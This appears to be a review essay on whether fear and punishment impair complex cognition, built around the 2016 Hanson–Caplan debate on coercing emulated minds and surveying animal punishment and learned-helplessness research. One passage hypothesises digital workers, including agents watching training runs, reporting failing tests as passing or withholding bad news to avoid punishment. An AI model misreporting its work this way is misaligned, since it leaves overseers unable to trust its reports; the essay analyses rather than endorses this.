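# Effects of fear, stress and punishment on complex cognitive performance

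## Where does the question come from, and what do its terms mean?

Aversive motivation is the use of outcomes an agent avoids, such as pain, threat or loss, to get it to act. Psychologists have studied its effects on learning and thought for more than a century, first in laboratory animals and later in students, soldiers and office staff. Everyday experience suggests that it can either help or impair performance. The threat of a late fee gets a taxpayer to finish a return, but the same person may go blank in front of an examiner. The effects are hardest to determine in demanding mental tasks, such as those that call for memory, a change of approach or a new idea.

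### The 2016 exchange over ems

Two economists at George Mason University extended the question to digital minds in an argument with each other. A digital worker is any mind or agent running on a computer that does economically useful work. An em is a digital worker made by emulating a particular human brain closely enough that it behaves as that person would. In 2016 one of the economists, Robin Hanson, published *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy in which ems do nearly all the work. He expected most ems to be poor and busy, but rarely in pain. Employers in advanced industrial jobs almost never use pain today, and he took this as a sign that it would seldom be useful with ems either.

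Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan quoted the passage in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), on the blog Bet On It, and objected that free workers can quit. An employer who hurt them would lose them, so modern offices would not use pain even if it worked well. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit (Stalin also kept engineers at work in prison laboratories), and Caplan thought fear of execution had driven them to finish the bomb quickly. Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour. He asked who thinks torture would make the few hundred most productive people in the world more productive in the long run. Caplan replied in a June 2016 post on the economics website Econlib, "If they're not free to quit, I think exactly that."

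Caplan also argued that punishment would work better on ems than it did on earlier slaves. A slave owner who sets a harsh quota usually does not know what each slave can do, so much of the punishment falls on people who were already doing their best. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves in ten. An em's owner could find out what it can do by copying it cheaply. In a July Econlib post, Caplan described how an owner could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they accomplish, and then threaten every other copy with horrible pain for falling short. He expected owners to copy docile people in the first place, which he said in another Econlib post would spare them the expense of torture.

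Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Oarsman Pay Parable* (2016). Most of the post concerns bosses who see only noisy results, workers who know more about the job than their boss, and resentful workers who turn to hidden sabotage. Only one sentence makes the cognitive argument, which is that the threat of pain can stress workers and stress makes it harder to think clearly. Hanson then wrote that "these issues" grow with the complexity of the work, by which he meant work that is more cognitive, adapts more to new local conditions, or takes place in larger organisations. He was referring to all his arguments together, so the remark does not separately support the one about clear thinking.

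That one sentence deserves separate treatment because fear could still impair an em's thinking even if its owner could see everything it did and knew exactly what it was capable of. Hanson's other arguments would lose most of their force under those conditions. The argument also answers Caplan's point about quitting, since fear may cloud a captive's thinking as much as an employee's. Caplan's trial has copies work under a death threat, which shows only what frightened ems can do. To find out whether fear worsens their performance, the owner would need to give the same tasks to a second batch of copies without the threat. Neither economist cited such an experiment.

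In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias (2016), Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery and found harsh control mostly in simple labour, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton, and milder treatment in households and in jobs that needed discretion, intelligence or creativity. He granted that threats of pain plausibly made plantation slaves produce more, which narrows the dispute to complex work. But the historical pattern is weak evidence about how fear affects thinking, because owners may have been gentler with skilled slaves for reasons other than keeping their minds clear. Bradley Hansen, an economic historian, also complained in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong.

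The answer affects how such an economy would turn out. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias (2016), Hanson traced the disagreement to productivity. Caplan expected competition to turn workers into docile slaves, absent strong moral resistance, because that arrangement would outcompete others. If punishment makes complex work worse, competition pushes away from slavery, at least for that work. Caplan also doubted that ems would be conscious, in which case his scenario would hurt nobody. But if fear diverts attention in a human brain, a faithful emulation of that brain should show the same diversion, whether or not it is conscious.

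Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the digital workers of late 2026 are software agents that run on language models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report whose figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company's agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours without help in October. Over the preceding months, their success rates were 79% at monitoring training runs (watching for problems in the long computations that produce a new model) and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Some of their work is thus routine or monitoring, and in OpenAI's September report high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what agents produced.

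### Fear, stress, punishment and the abilities at risk

Fear is the response to a danger that is present or about to arrive, as when a lorry swerves into a cyclist's lane. Anxiety is the response to a danger that is uncertain or further off, as when a patient waits a week for a scan result. The boundary is blurry, and many experiments probably produce both.

Stress, the wider term, covers the bodily and mental response to a threat or demand, including a faster heartbeat and the release of hormones such as adrenaline and cortisol. A job interview brings on acute stress, which lasts minutes to hours. Months of caring for a parent with dementia can bring on chronic stress, which recurs or continues for weeks or longer. In Caplan's scheme, the trial copies would be under acute stress if the trial were short, while the workforce that inherited their quota would be under chronic stress. An em that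 can meet the quota for an afternoon may be unable to meet it after a year.

In the psychology of learning, punishment is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows less frequent. A speeding fine is punishment in this sense only if the driver speeds less afterwards. People often confuse punishment with negative reinforcement, which strengthens a behaviour because the behaviour ends or prevents something unpleasant. For example, a passenger buckles the seat belt to stop the car's chime, and next time buckles it sooner. "Negative" refers to taking the chime away. Caplan's scheme contains both processes. Pain after a poor day's output would punish slacking, and an em that worked hard all day to prevent the pain would be acting under negative reinforcement. If the threat worked, the em would rarely feel the pain but would spend most of its working life avoiding it.

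The question mainly concerns the executive functions, the abilities that direct thought and action. The main ones are working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate a small amount of information at once; inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual or tempting response; and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules, tasks or ways of seeing a problem. Someone cooking an unfamiliar dish uses all three to keep the quantities in mind while chopping, ignore a buzzing phone, and change the plan when the cream turns out to be sour. A programmer tracing a fault through a large program does much the same for hours.

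### How to read an effect size

Studies of stress measure performance in units that do not compare: seconds, errors, ideas per minute. Researchers get round this by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is an effect size, usually written *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of stressed group} - \text{average of unstressed group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

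If unstressed people average 100 points on a memory test, with a standard deviation of 15, and stressed people average 97, then *d* = (97 − 100) / 15 = −0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group, instead of the 50th. An effect of −0.50 would put that person at the 31st percentile, and −0.80 at the 21st. As a rough convention, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Some papers report *g* instead, which is *d* with a slight correction for small samples and is interpreted the same way.

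An effect of −0.20 would be hard to notice in any one person. Pick one stressed and one unstressed person at random, and the stressed one still comes out ahead about 44% of the time. For exceptional work the same shift can matter more. If only scores above 130 are of any use, the share of people who get there falls from 2.3% to 1.4%, a loss of nearly two fifths from a change of three points in the average. (This assumes that stress moves the whole curve down without changing its width, which need not be true.)

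### Three possible routes of harm

Hanson's sentence about clear thinking describes one way aversive motivation could damage complex work. There are at least two others, and they would require different evidence.

Punishment may simply teach too little, because a penalty marks one action as wrong without showing which of the others is right. Suppose a worker has ten possible fixes for a fault, exactly one of which works, and no reason to favour any of them. Learning that a particular fix is right provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information. Learning that it is wrong leaves nine candidates and provides only log₂ (10/9), or about 0.15 bits. With two options the gap vanishes, because ruling out one identifies the other. The handicap therefore grows with the number of things one might try, which is part of what makes work complex. However, a worker who knows that every mistake brings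 a penalty can learn just as much from the absence of a penalty as from being told that a fix is right. Punishment teaches less when penalties are inconsistent, because the absence of one no longer shows that the action was right. None of this requires fear, so the argument applies equally to a program that receives numerical penalties.

Hanson's cognitive argument proper is that fear may also take up mental capacity. Working memory is small, so a worker who uses part of it to think about coming pain has less for the task. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that an em would spend processing cycles remembering and anticipating torture, and that beyond some "trauma point" the lost cycles would outweigh the output gained. Caplan can accept that some capacity is lost, as long as the extra effort more than makes up for it. In a crude model where output is effort multiplied by capacity, a threat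 that raises effort by 20% and cuts capacity by 10% still raises output by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If the worker was already trying hard and the threat adds only 5% to effort, the same loss of capacity lowers output by 5.5%. Picking cotton needs little working memory, so the loss may matter little there. The main disagreement is over how fast the loss grows as work becomes more mentally demanding, and the 2016 posts contain no measurement of that.

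Finally, fear may distort what workers report. An engineer who expects pain for a delay has a reason to describe a failing test as a passing one. That report would mislead everyone who relies on it, even if the engineer is thinking clearly and bears the boss no grudge. Fear could therefore hurt even mentally undemanding work. Watching a training run, for example, is routine enough that a worker with a crowded working memory might still do it adequately. But the job is largely to pass on bad news, and a worker that has learned to expect punishment for bad news may withhold it.

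## What does punishment teach an animal, and what does it leave untaught?

Laboratory animals provide the oldest evidence on two possible harms of punishment, that it teaches too little and that fear interferes with work. An experimenter can give a rat shocks that would be unethical to give a person, and can control exactly which action each shock follows. The tasks are simple, usually pressing a lever or choosing between two paths, so the results are better evidence about learning than about complex thought.

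### Work that stops when a tone sounds

In 1941 the American psychologists William Estes and B. F. Skinner trained hungry rats to press a lever that occasionally delivered food. While a rat was pressing, they sounded a three-minute tone that ended with an electric shock. The tone made no difference at first, according to Annau's (1960) master's thesis. After several days of tones and shocks, the rats pressed less while the tone was on. Psychologists call this drop in ongoing behaviour "conditioned suppression" when it occurs during a signal that predicts pain.

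Researchers usually measure it by counting presses just before the signal (A) and in an equal period during the signal (B):

$$\text{suppression ratio} = \frac{B}{A + B}$$

Suppose a rat presses 40 times in the three minutes before the tone and 10 times during the three-minute tone. Its ratio is 10 / (40 + 10) = 0.20. A rat that ignores the tone scores 0.5, and a rat that stops pressing completely scores 0. A ratio of 0.20 means that pressing has fallen by three quarters, so the scale is easy to misread.

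The shock came whether or not the rats pressed, so a rat that stopped pressing only went longer without food. Similarly, an em whose owner hurt it every evening, no matter how well it had worked, might get little done in the late afternoon.

### Shock for a habit that no longer pays

Three years later Estes published experiments on punishment, in which the rat's own press brought the shock. He stopped the food when the shocks began, so he was measuring how fast rats stop pressing once it no longer brings food, a process called extinction. Severe shock made them press less than rats that had only lost their food, but pressing picked up again when Estes turned the shock off. Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, described how the effect depended on the severity of the shock and how long the punishment went on. Ten minutes of mild shock didn't change the number of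 presses a rat made before giving up or the time it took to give up. Ten minutes of severe shock reduced the number of presses but not the time, and an hour of severe shock reduced both.

Many psychologists remembered only that Estes's rats went back to pressing the lever, and concluded that punishment suppresses a habit for a while without weakening it. In 1966 Nathan Azrin and William Holz suggested that the shock could have served as a sign that no food was available, and that the pain itself might have mattered little. The rats had never been shocked while pressing still produced food, because the shocks began just as the food stopped. On this account, the rats tried again when the shocks ended because conditions looked more like the days when pressing had produced food.

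Holz and Azrin already had evidence that shock could become a sign of food. In a 1961 experiment, they gave pigeons some sessions in which pecking a key brought both food and shock, and others in which it brought neither. When they later withheld the food, the pigeons pecked far faster if pecking still produced shocks.

Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested the suggestion more than half a century later in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, using three groups of rats. All three groups earned food only in the first phase, but the timing of the shocks differed between groups.

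| Group | Phase 1: food | Phase 2: no food | Phase 3: no food | Phase 4: no food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-P-N-N | shock | shock | no shock | no shock |
| P-N-P-N | shock | no shock | shock | no shock |
| N-P-N-N | no shock | shock | no shock | no shock |

The third group repeats Estes's arrangement. The middle group best separates the two explanations, because its rats had received shock only while the lever produced food. If shock worked mainly as a sign, its return in phase 3 should have signalled food and increased their pressing, whereas if the pain mattered more, pressing should have fallen. Shahan and colleagues found some evidence of signalling in the third group. Every other change in pressing appeared to come from the pain or its removal. Azrin and Holz were therefore partly right about Estes's experiment, but their explanation does not cover punishment in general.

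Shahan and colleagues also doubted that the temporary suppression of behaviour by punishment shows it to be weaker than reward. That conclusion assumes that reward strengthens behaviour directly, which they reject. Rats also stop pressing a lever when it no longer delivers food, but nobody takes this as evidence that they learned nothing from the food.

### Fear of the place and knowledge of the act

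Estes also gave some rats shocks about every 30 seconds, but never during a press or just after one. These rats cut their pressing about as much as rats that were shocked for pressing. If that held generally, punishment would only frighten an animal, without teaching it which of its acts was at fault.

Later experiments found that rats react differently to shocks caused by their own actions and shocks that come regardless of what they do. In 1955 Howard Hunt and Joseph Brady gave two groups of rats the same three-minute signal. In one group, every press during the signal brought a shock. The other group received two shocks as the signal ended, whatever they had done. Both groups almost stopped pressing during the signal. But the rats whose shocks had nothing to do with pressing also pressed less on days without signals or shocks, and took much longer to recover when the shocks ended for good.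 They crouched, froze and defecated during the signal, while the rats whose presses caused the shocks mostly started to press and then stopped short. Church noted that the two groups did not receive equal numbers of shocks, though Hunt and Brady thought this probably didn't explain the difference. Annau and his colleague Leon Kamin later found that a shock of 0.28 milliamperes, too weak to produce conditioned suppression, still reduced pressing when the press itself caused it.

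Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, recommended testing whether a rat is generally frightened or has learned which act brings the pain. The rat gets two levers that both deliver food, but only one also delivers shock. A generally frightened rat slows down on both levers, while a rat that has learned which act brings the pain stops pressing the punished lever and keeps pressing the other. *Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex Regulates Instrumental Conditioned Punishment, but not Pavlovian Conditioned Fear* describes a design of this kind, in which each lever earned a pellet about every 30 seconds. Roughly once a minute, one lever also produced a warning signal and a shock, and the other produced a harmless signal. As the title indicates, this region at the front of the rat's brain matters for learning about the punished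 lever but not for fear of a signal.

General fear dominates early in training, according to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues. The rat is wary of the chamber, the lever and the sound the lever makes. Once it stops pressing, the shocks stop, and its fear of these things gradually fades. Over the same sessions, it increasingly learns the specific lesson that pressing the lever brings the shock. This sequence depends on the rat being able to find out what is safe. Even a tone placed between the press and the shock can slow the specific lesson, because the tone predicts the shock better than the press does. Similarly, a manager who always summons people to the office before punishing them may mostly teach them to fear being summoned.

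In complex work, it is harder to learn which action led to punishment. A software fault may come to light weeks and dozens of decisions after someone introduced it, and the programmer punished for it may never learn which decision was wrong. Judging by the animal evidence, that programmer would probably stay in the early, fearful stage longer than a rat with two levers.

### What makes punishment work

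The effect of a punishment depends greatly on its strength. In 1962 Eileen Karsh trained rats to run down an alley for food, then gave them a shock along with the food once a day for 40 days. At 75 volts their speed did not clearly change. At 150 volts they slowed down but kept running, and at 300 or 600 volts they stopped within a few days. In his address *Punishment* (1964), the psychologist Richard Solomon used this range of outcomes to argue that laboratories had disagreed for so long about whether punishment works because they had been using different shocks.

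Harsh punishment also works better if it is harsh from the start. When Neal Miller raised the shock gradually during training, a 335-volt shock later disrupted his rats much less than it disrupted rats that had never received one. But Church expected that at high intensities animals would hardly respond at all, whether or not their own acts had caused the shock. An owner who punishes more harshly may therefore suppress more behavior but teach the animal less about which act to avoid.

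Delay weakens punishment. Kamin taught rats to cross a box when a signal came on, then began to shock them for crossing, either at once or up to 40 seconds later. The longer the delay, the more they went on crossing. Even rats shocked after 40 seconds crossed much less than rats that received no shock, so the pain had some general effect even when it did not closely follow the act. Inconsistency also weakens punishment. A shock that suppresses pecking in pigeons when it follows most pecks may have no effect when it follows only occasional ones.

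The condition most relevant to complex work is whether the animal has something else to do. In 1943 John Whiting and O. H. Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it. When the rats gave it up, the experimenters opened a second route to food, and the rats never went back to the first. Solomon argued that with an alternative like this, even very weak punishment can have very lasting effects. Most of the experiments in which the effects of punishment wore off had offered no other way to get food, so a hungry rat eventually risked the shock rather than starve.

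A hungry rat punished for taking one route to food can still take another if one is available. When there are only two routes, punishing the rat for taking one also shows it that the other is correct, which helps to explain why punishment seems so effective in two-choice experiments. In 1934 Karl Muenzinger had rats choose between a black card and a white one, with food behind the right choice. Rats that also received a mild shock for wrong choices made an average of 10.8 errors in 100 trials, compared with 30.0 for rats that received only the food. Most later experiments had similar results, though the advantage should shrink with more options.

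Some of the benefit Muenzinger found from shock may not have come from the information it gave. He shocked another group for *correct* choices, and they too learned faster than rats that received no shock. He suspected that shock made the rats pause and look at the cards. To test this, he and his colleagues put a gap in the floor just after the choice point or held the rats there for a while, and both methods sped up learning without pain. Other laboratories got mixed results from shocking correct choices, and some found that it slowed learning, so pausing cannot be the whole explanation. Still, an owner who wanted ems to check their work more carefully could try enforced delays before resorting to torture.

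### Side effects

Critics have long warned that punishment has harmful side effects, and the psychologist Murray Sidman collected many of these warnings in *Coercion and Its Fallout*. Animal studies confirm that these effects can occur, but they occur less consistently than the warnings suggest.

Punishing one act can suppress others. The rats that froze in Hunt and Brady's experiment had more or less stopped doing anything, not just pressing the lever. In other experiments, animals instead responded more in situations where responding was safe. *Punishment* (Dunham, 1971) explains why they might. If a gerbil divides its time between eating, drinking and shredding paper, and is shocked for eating, every minute it spends shredding is a minute without shocks. Punishing eating therefore rewards everything else the gerbil does, useful or not. By the same reasoning, an owner who punished ems for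 failed experiments would make it safer for them to do anything other than run experiments, such as tidying old code.

Animals will also learn a response whose only benefit is ending a session that delivers both food and shock. Caplan's captive ems could not quit, but they might still find smaller ways to escape work that exposed them to pain.

Shock can also produce aggression. Dunham found that a shocked gerbil bites the floor grid hard and attacks any other gerbil in the cage. But pain is not necessary. Azrin (1981) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he and his colleagues produced attacks just by ending a supply of food that an animal had been earning. An employer who stopped paying bonuses might see similar aggression in people without having threatened anyone.

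When punishment ends, the punished behaviour can rebound. Azrin gave pigeons a mild shock for every peck, and their pecking slowed for a time, then returned to its usual rate. When he switched the shocks off, they briefly pecked faster than they would have without the punishment. Recovery can also depend on place. Rats that learn to press a lever for food in one chamber, and stop after being punished in another, start pressing again when they return to the first.

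In *Punishment and its putative fallout*, Fontes and Shahan (2021) reviewed Sidman's list of side effects. They called his worries reasonable but found little strong evidence that the effects always occur, last long, or are specific to punishment. They also thought there was too little research to say when to expect them. *Dimensões ético-políticas da coerção* (2026), a Brazilian paper, argues that rewards can have similar side effects, which makes it hard to define coercion by those effects.

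Rigidity would be the most damaging side effect for complex work, but the animal evidence for it is thin. Solomon described rats learning a maze with food for right turns and shock for wrong ones. They were upset early on but looked eager to start once they had mastered the maze. He asked whether their steady choices reflected rigidity or good learning, and proposed reversing the correct turn to see whether they adapted more slowly than rats taught with food alone. Church cited some evidence, from Whiting and Mowrer, that punishment can speed up such a reversal. In a more recent experiment, *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, the inflexible rats were the ones that kept seeking the drug despite punishment. Habitual pressing beforehand did not predict which rats would do this, so it is unclear whether rigidity made them resist the punishment. None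 of this supports a general claim that punished animals become inflexible, at least when they can tell which choice is safe.

### Does punishment only suppress?

A character in Skinner's utopian novel *Walden Two* (1948) claims that punishment does not make an act less likely in the long run. In an address, Solomon called this belief a legend. He noted that evidence against it had existed since the 1920s and that strong shocks can stop a behaviour permanently. He also found it odd that critics thought punishment too weak to control behaviour but strong enough to cause neurosis. By the end, he conceded that Skinner's view was right under some conditions and that too little was still known about punishment to choose confidently between the two views.

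Skinner's own explanation does not quite support the slogan's second meaning, that punishment can stop an old behaviour but cannot create a new one. In *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, he wrote that a shocked rat comes to fear the lever, and that anything it does to reduce the fear should grow stronger. So the rat does learn a new behaviour, though it may be as simple as sitting in a corner.

Avoidance learning provides clearer evidence. If the gate at one end of an alley opens five seconds before the floor is electrified, a rat will usually learn to run to the safe end in time. Sidman devised a version with no warning signal. In the form described in *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer*, a shock comes every 5 seconds unless the rat crosses to the other side of its box, and each crossing gives it 30 seconds without shock. A rat that did nothing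 would receive 300 shocks in a 25-minute session, but about 50 well-spaced crossings would prevent nearly all of them. The rat then works steadily with very little pain, which is roughly what Caplan expected from frightened ems.

A signal for shock, like the tone that slowed Estes and Skinner's rats, can make an animal respond faster if it is already working to avoid shock. The drop in output seen in conditioned suppression may therefore be a poor guide to how fear affects workers whose only motive is to escape punishment.

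But the behaviour can be hard to undo, because an animal that always runs in time never finds out that the experimenter has disconnected the shock. Punishing it for running may make the behaviour more persistent. In 1949, Gwinn taught rats to run around a circular alley to escape shock, then began shocking them for running. They kept running for longer than rats he did not punish, and stronger shocks made them persist more. Not every laboratory has reproduced this. In a later experiment, rats quit sooner when the punishment differed from the original threat (a loud horn for rats trained with shock, or the reverse) than when it was the same.

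Animals also learn some avoidance responses more easily than others. Solomon reported that many dogs learned to run between two compartments after 5 to 15 practice trials, while dogs that had to lift a paw took about 200 to 600. He attributed the slower learning to the speed of the paw reflex, which shock triggers in about a third of a second. He found that people also had trouble learning to avoid shock by twitching a toe but quickly learned to do it by moving a knob. Robert Bolles, another psychologist, thought animals most readily learn to avoid pain by doing what their species naturally does in danger. Dunham agreed that acts provoked by shock have an advantage, but he thought it came from timing, because whatever an animal does right after a shock is likely to be followed by a period without shock.

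In all of these experiments, the experimenters chose the safe response in advance, and it was one the animal could already perform. The animal only had to learn to run, cross or turn a knob more often. A programmer looking for an unknown fault first has to work out what to do, and a threat of pain gives them a reason to try without any information about the answer.

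## What happens when the punishment cannot be controlled?

In most punishment experiments, an animal could avoid the shock by leaving the lever alone or taking another path. Hunt and Brady's rats recovered slowly from shocks they could not avoid, an early sign that lacking control makes the effects of punishment worse. In the 1960s, researchers studying dogs found that an animal that has had no control over pain may later fail to escape pain it could easily end.

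*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes an accidental discovery by two graduate students in Richard Solomon's laboratory. The students had repeatedly given dogs a tone followed by a shock that the dogs could not prevent. When they later tried to teach these dogs to escape shock in a different apparatus, most of the dogs never learned.

### Dogs that stopped trying

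In *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) left out the tone. They strapped each dog into a cloth hammock and gave it 64 five-second shocks, about 90 seconds apart. The next day they put the dog in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor unless the dog had already jumped the barrier. Once the shock began, the dog could end it by jumping. Otherwise it lasted 50 seconds.

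Five of the eight dogs never escaped, compared with one of eight that had received no shocks in the hammock. At the first shock in the box, the passive dogs barked and ran about like the others, but they soon fell silent and waited for it to stop. Occasionally one jumped the barrier, which ended the shock, but then sat through the next one. They were physically able to jump, since some hopped over between trials.

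To test whether the dogs had got used to shock, Overmier and Seligman gave another group a stronger shock in the box. Those dogs still failed to escape on 54 of 80 trials, compared with 16 of 80 for unshocked dogs. To rule out the possibility that the dogs had learned to ease the pain in the hammock by tensing their muscles, and were still doing so in the box, the experimenters paralysed eight dogs with curare during the hammock shocks so that they could not practise any movement. Three of them never escaped the next day, while all eight dogs given curare without shock escaped at least once. The effect faded quickly, and dogs that waited 48 hours or more between the hammock and the box did about as well as unshocked dogs.

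None of this separated the effect of lacking control from the effect of pain, because the shocked dogs had experienced both. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated them using three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group received 64 shocks in a hammock and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the yoked group had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the escape group's average for that shock. The third group received no shocks. A day later, the researchers put all three groups in the two-compartment box.

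| Group | Treatment in the hammock | Average failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | could end each shock | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | same shocks, no control | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| Unshocked | no shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The escape and yoked groups had received equal amounts of shock, so the difference between them must come from whether the dogs could control it. The escape group also did about as well as the unshocked dogs, so controllable shock had done little lasting harm to their ability to learn this task. Seligman and Maier had dropped two dogs from the escape group for failing to learn the panel, which could have made that group look better, although they later tested one of the two in the box and it escaped normally. A week after the test, five of the six most passive yoked dogs again failed on every trial. The effect lasted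 much longer than the 48 hours in the earlier experiment, possibly because the dogs had now been helpless in the box itself.

### Learning that nothing works

Seligman and Maier thought the yoked dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. In later work the two expressed this idea by comparing two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{shock ends} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{shock ends} \mid \text{no act})$$

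If a shock stops within a second 90% of the time after a press and 10% of the time without one, the difference is 0.80 and pressing is well worth the effort. For a yoked dog, the difference was zero for everything it tried. According to the theory, such a dog comes to expect zero in new places too, so it has less reason to try, and when it escapes by luck it has trouble learning from it. Psychologists call the resulting passivity and poor learning "learned helplessness".

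The theory predicted that earlier experience of control would protect a dog, and Seligman and Maier found that it did. Dogs that learned to jump the barrier before receiving inescapable shocks in the hammock kept jumping afterwards. They also pressed the useless panels more during those shocks than dogs without the earlier training. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) reported in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* that even helpless dogs could recover if the experimenters repeatedly made them perform the movement that ended the shock.

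Researchers have since produced helplessness in mice, rats and fish, according to the review *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, but many animals resist it. One study cited in *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* found it in only 22% of mice. In *Functional and Dysfunctional Neuroplasticity in Learning to Cope with Stress*, Cabib, Campus and colleagues (2020) compared two inbred strains and reported that only one becomes helpless after inescapable shock. They also pointed out that giving up can be sensible, because a rat in a tank of water with no way out saves energy by floating and can use that energy if a way out appears. Passivity becomes a problem when it persists in a place where the animal could escape.

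### From shocks to anagrams

Experiments on students, usually with loud noise instead of shock, came closer to testing mental work than jumping a barrier did. Hiroto (1974) reproduced the helplessness with noise that some students could turn off and others could not. Students who were told that the outcome depended on chance were more helpless than those who were told it depended on skill.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, then tested whether helplessness learned from noise would carry over to problem solving. Students heard 45 bursts of a 90-decibel tone. One group could stop each burst by pressing a button four times. A yoked group heard identical bursts and was told that there was a way to stop them, but the button did nothing. A third group heard the same bursts and was told just to sit and listen. Everyone then had up to 100 seconds to solve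 each of 20 anagrams, all with their letters scrambled in the same order, such as IARDT for "triad".

The yoked students solved fewer anagrams and took longer than either of the other groups. But they weren't reliably slower to notice that the letters always came in the same order, which was the part of the task most like finding a new approach.

In another experiment, this time without noise, Hiroto and Seligman asked students to work out which feature of a pattern was "correct". For some students, the experimenter said "correct" and "incorrect" on a fixed schedule, so there was nothing to find. Three such problems had no reliable effect on later anagram solving, but when Hiroto and Seligman repeated the experiment with four, these students did worse. The results are suggestive at best, because each group had only eight students, the effect appeared only on the second attempt, and the main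 comparisons used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to count as significant.

The unsolvable problems also mixed lack of control with failure, because the experimenter told those students that their final answers were wrong. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* examined what made such failure harmful. Participants again solved anagrams less well after unsolvable problems. But depressed participants did much better when they attributed their failure to the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. This suggests that failure makes people helpless only when it also makes them doubt their ability.

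Recent human experiments have had trouble reproducing the cognitive damage. Meine, Schüler and colleagues (2020), in *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans*, compared people who could end unpleasant stimulation, yoked partners who could not, and people who received none. The yoked group was no worse at escaping in a later test. On a working memory task, only the group with control scored reliably below the unstressed group. In a follow-up with 98 people and a revised procedure, yoked participants felt more helpless but became more active, not passive. Their efforts seemed inefficient, as they moved about more for each successful escape.

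Wanke, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *(Lack of) Effects of noradrenergic stimulation on human working memory performance*, tested 121 people on a task in which they had to say whether each number matched one shown several places earlier. Beforehand, some participants could learn to avoid electric shocks, while their yoked partners received the same shocks with no way to avoid them. Control made no difference to working memory, although an earlier experiment from the same laboratory had found that it did. The effect in animals is therefore much better established than any lasting damage to human thinking. However, half an hour of shocks chosen to be unpleasant but not painful may be too mild to show what torture would do.

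### A theory turned around

Maier and Seligman now believe that passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals with control learn something that switches it off. This reverses their original theory, in which animals became passive because they learned that their actions were useless. That theory assumed that nothing important happened to animals that could end the shock. It also did not easily explain why helplessness usually wears off in two or three days, since an animal should not forget such a lesson so soon.

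The evidence comes mostly from male rats. A rat sits in a small box and turns a wheel to end shocks to its tail, while a yoked rat gets the same shocks but has a wheel that does nothing. Baratta and colleagues trace the yoked rat's later passivity to the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of roughly 30,000 neurons in the brainstem. About a third of these release serotonin, a chemical messenger that increases fear in one of the regions they reach and inhibits escape in another. Inescapable shock activates the serotonin neurons much more intensely than escapable shock does. If researchers destroy the nucleus, or block its serotonin neurons during the shocks, the rats later escape normally. If they activate those neurons with a drug, rats become passive without having been shocked. The neurons also stay oversensitive for a few days after inescapable shock, which would explain why helplessness is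 brief.

The nucleus probably cannot detect whether turning the wheel ends the shock, because it lacks the necessary sensory and motor connections. Baratta and colleagues attribute this detection to a circuit that includes the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that can quieten the serotonin neurons. When researchers silenced this region in rats that could end the shocks, the rats learned to turn the wheel as well as usual but were later as helpless as yoked rats. When researchers instead stimulated the region in yoked rats during the shocks, those rats later escaped normally, even though they had never had control. Both results conflict with the idea that helplessness comes from learning that one has no control, which predicts that only the rats able to end the shocks would be protected.

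Rats that could control shock in adolescence were still protected against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later. But this protection depends on how the animal learns. Female rats turned the wheel as well as males did but got no protection, apparently because they learned to turn it as a habit, which uses a different circuit. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, their learning shifted away from the habit circuit, and control protected them too. Controllable shock is still harmful. Rats with and without control release similar amounts of stress hormones, and both lose some of their preference for sugar water.

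The evidence in humans is more limited. In *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* (2021), Wade‐Bohleber, Haugg and colleagues scanned 25 adults who saw an arrow indicating whether they could influence the length of a coming sound. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was higher when people expected control, even though the button they pressed did nothing. This fits the rat research but does not show that the activity protected anyone from helplessness. Wade‐Bohleber and colleagues described earlier human findings as limited and partly contradictory.

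Under the original theory, an owner who used pain to make ems work only had to avoid teaching them that effort was useless. If passivity is instead the default response to prolonged pain, ems will become passive unless they can tell that their actions bring relief.

### When punishment depends on luck

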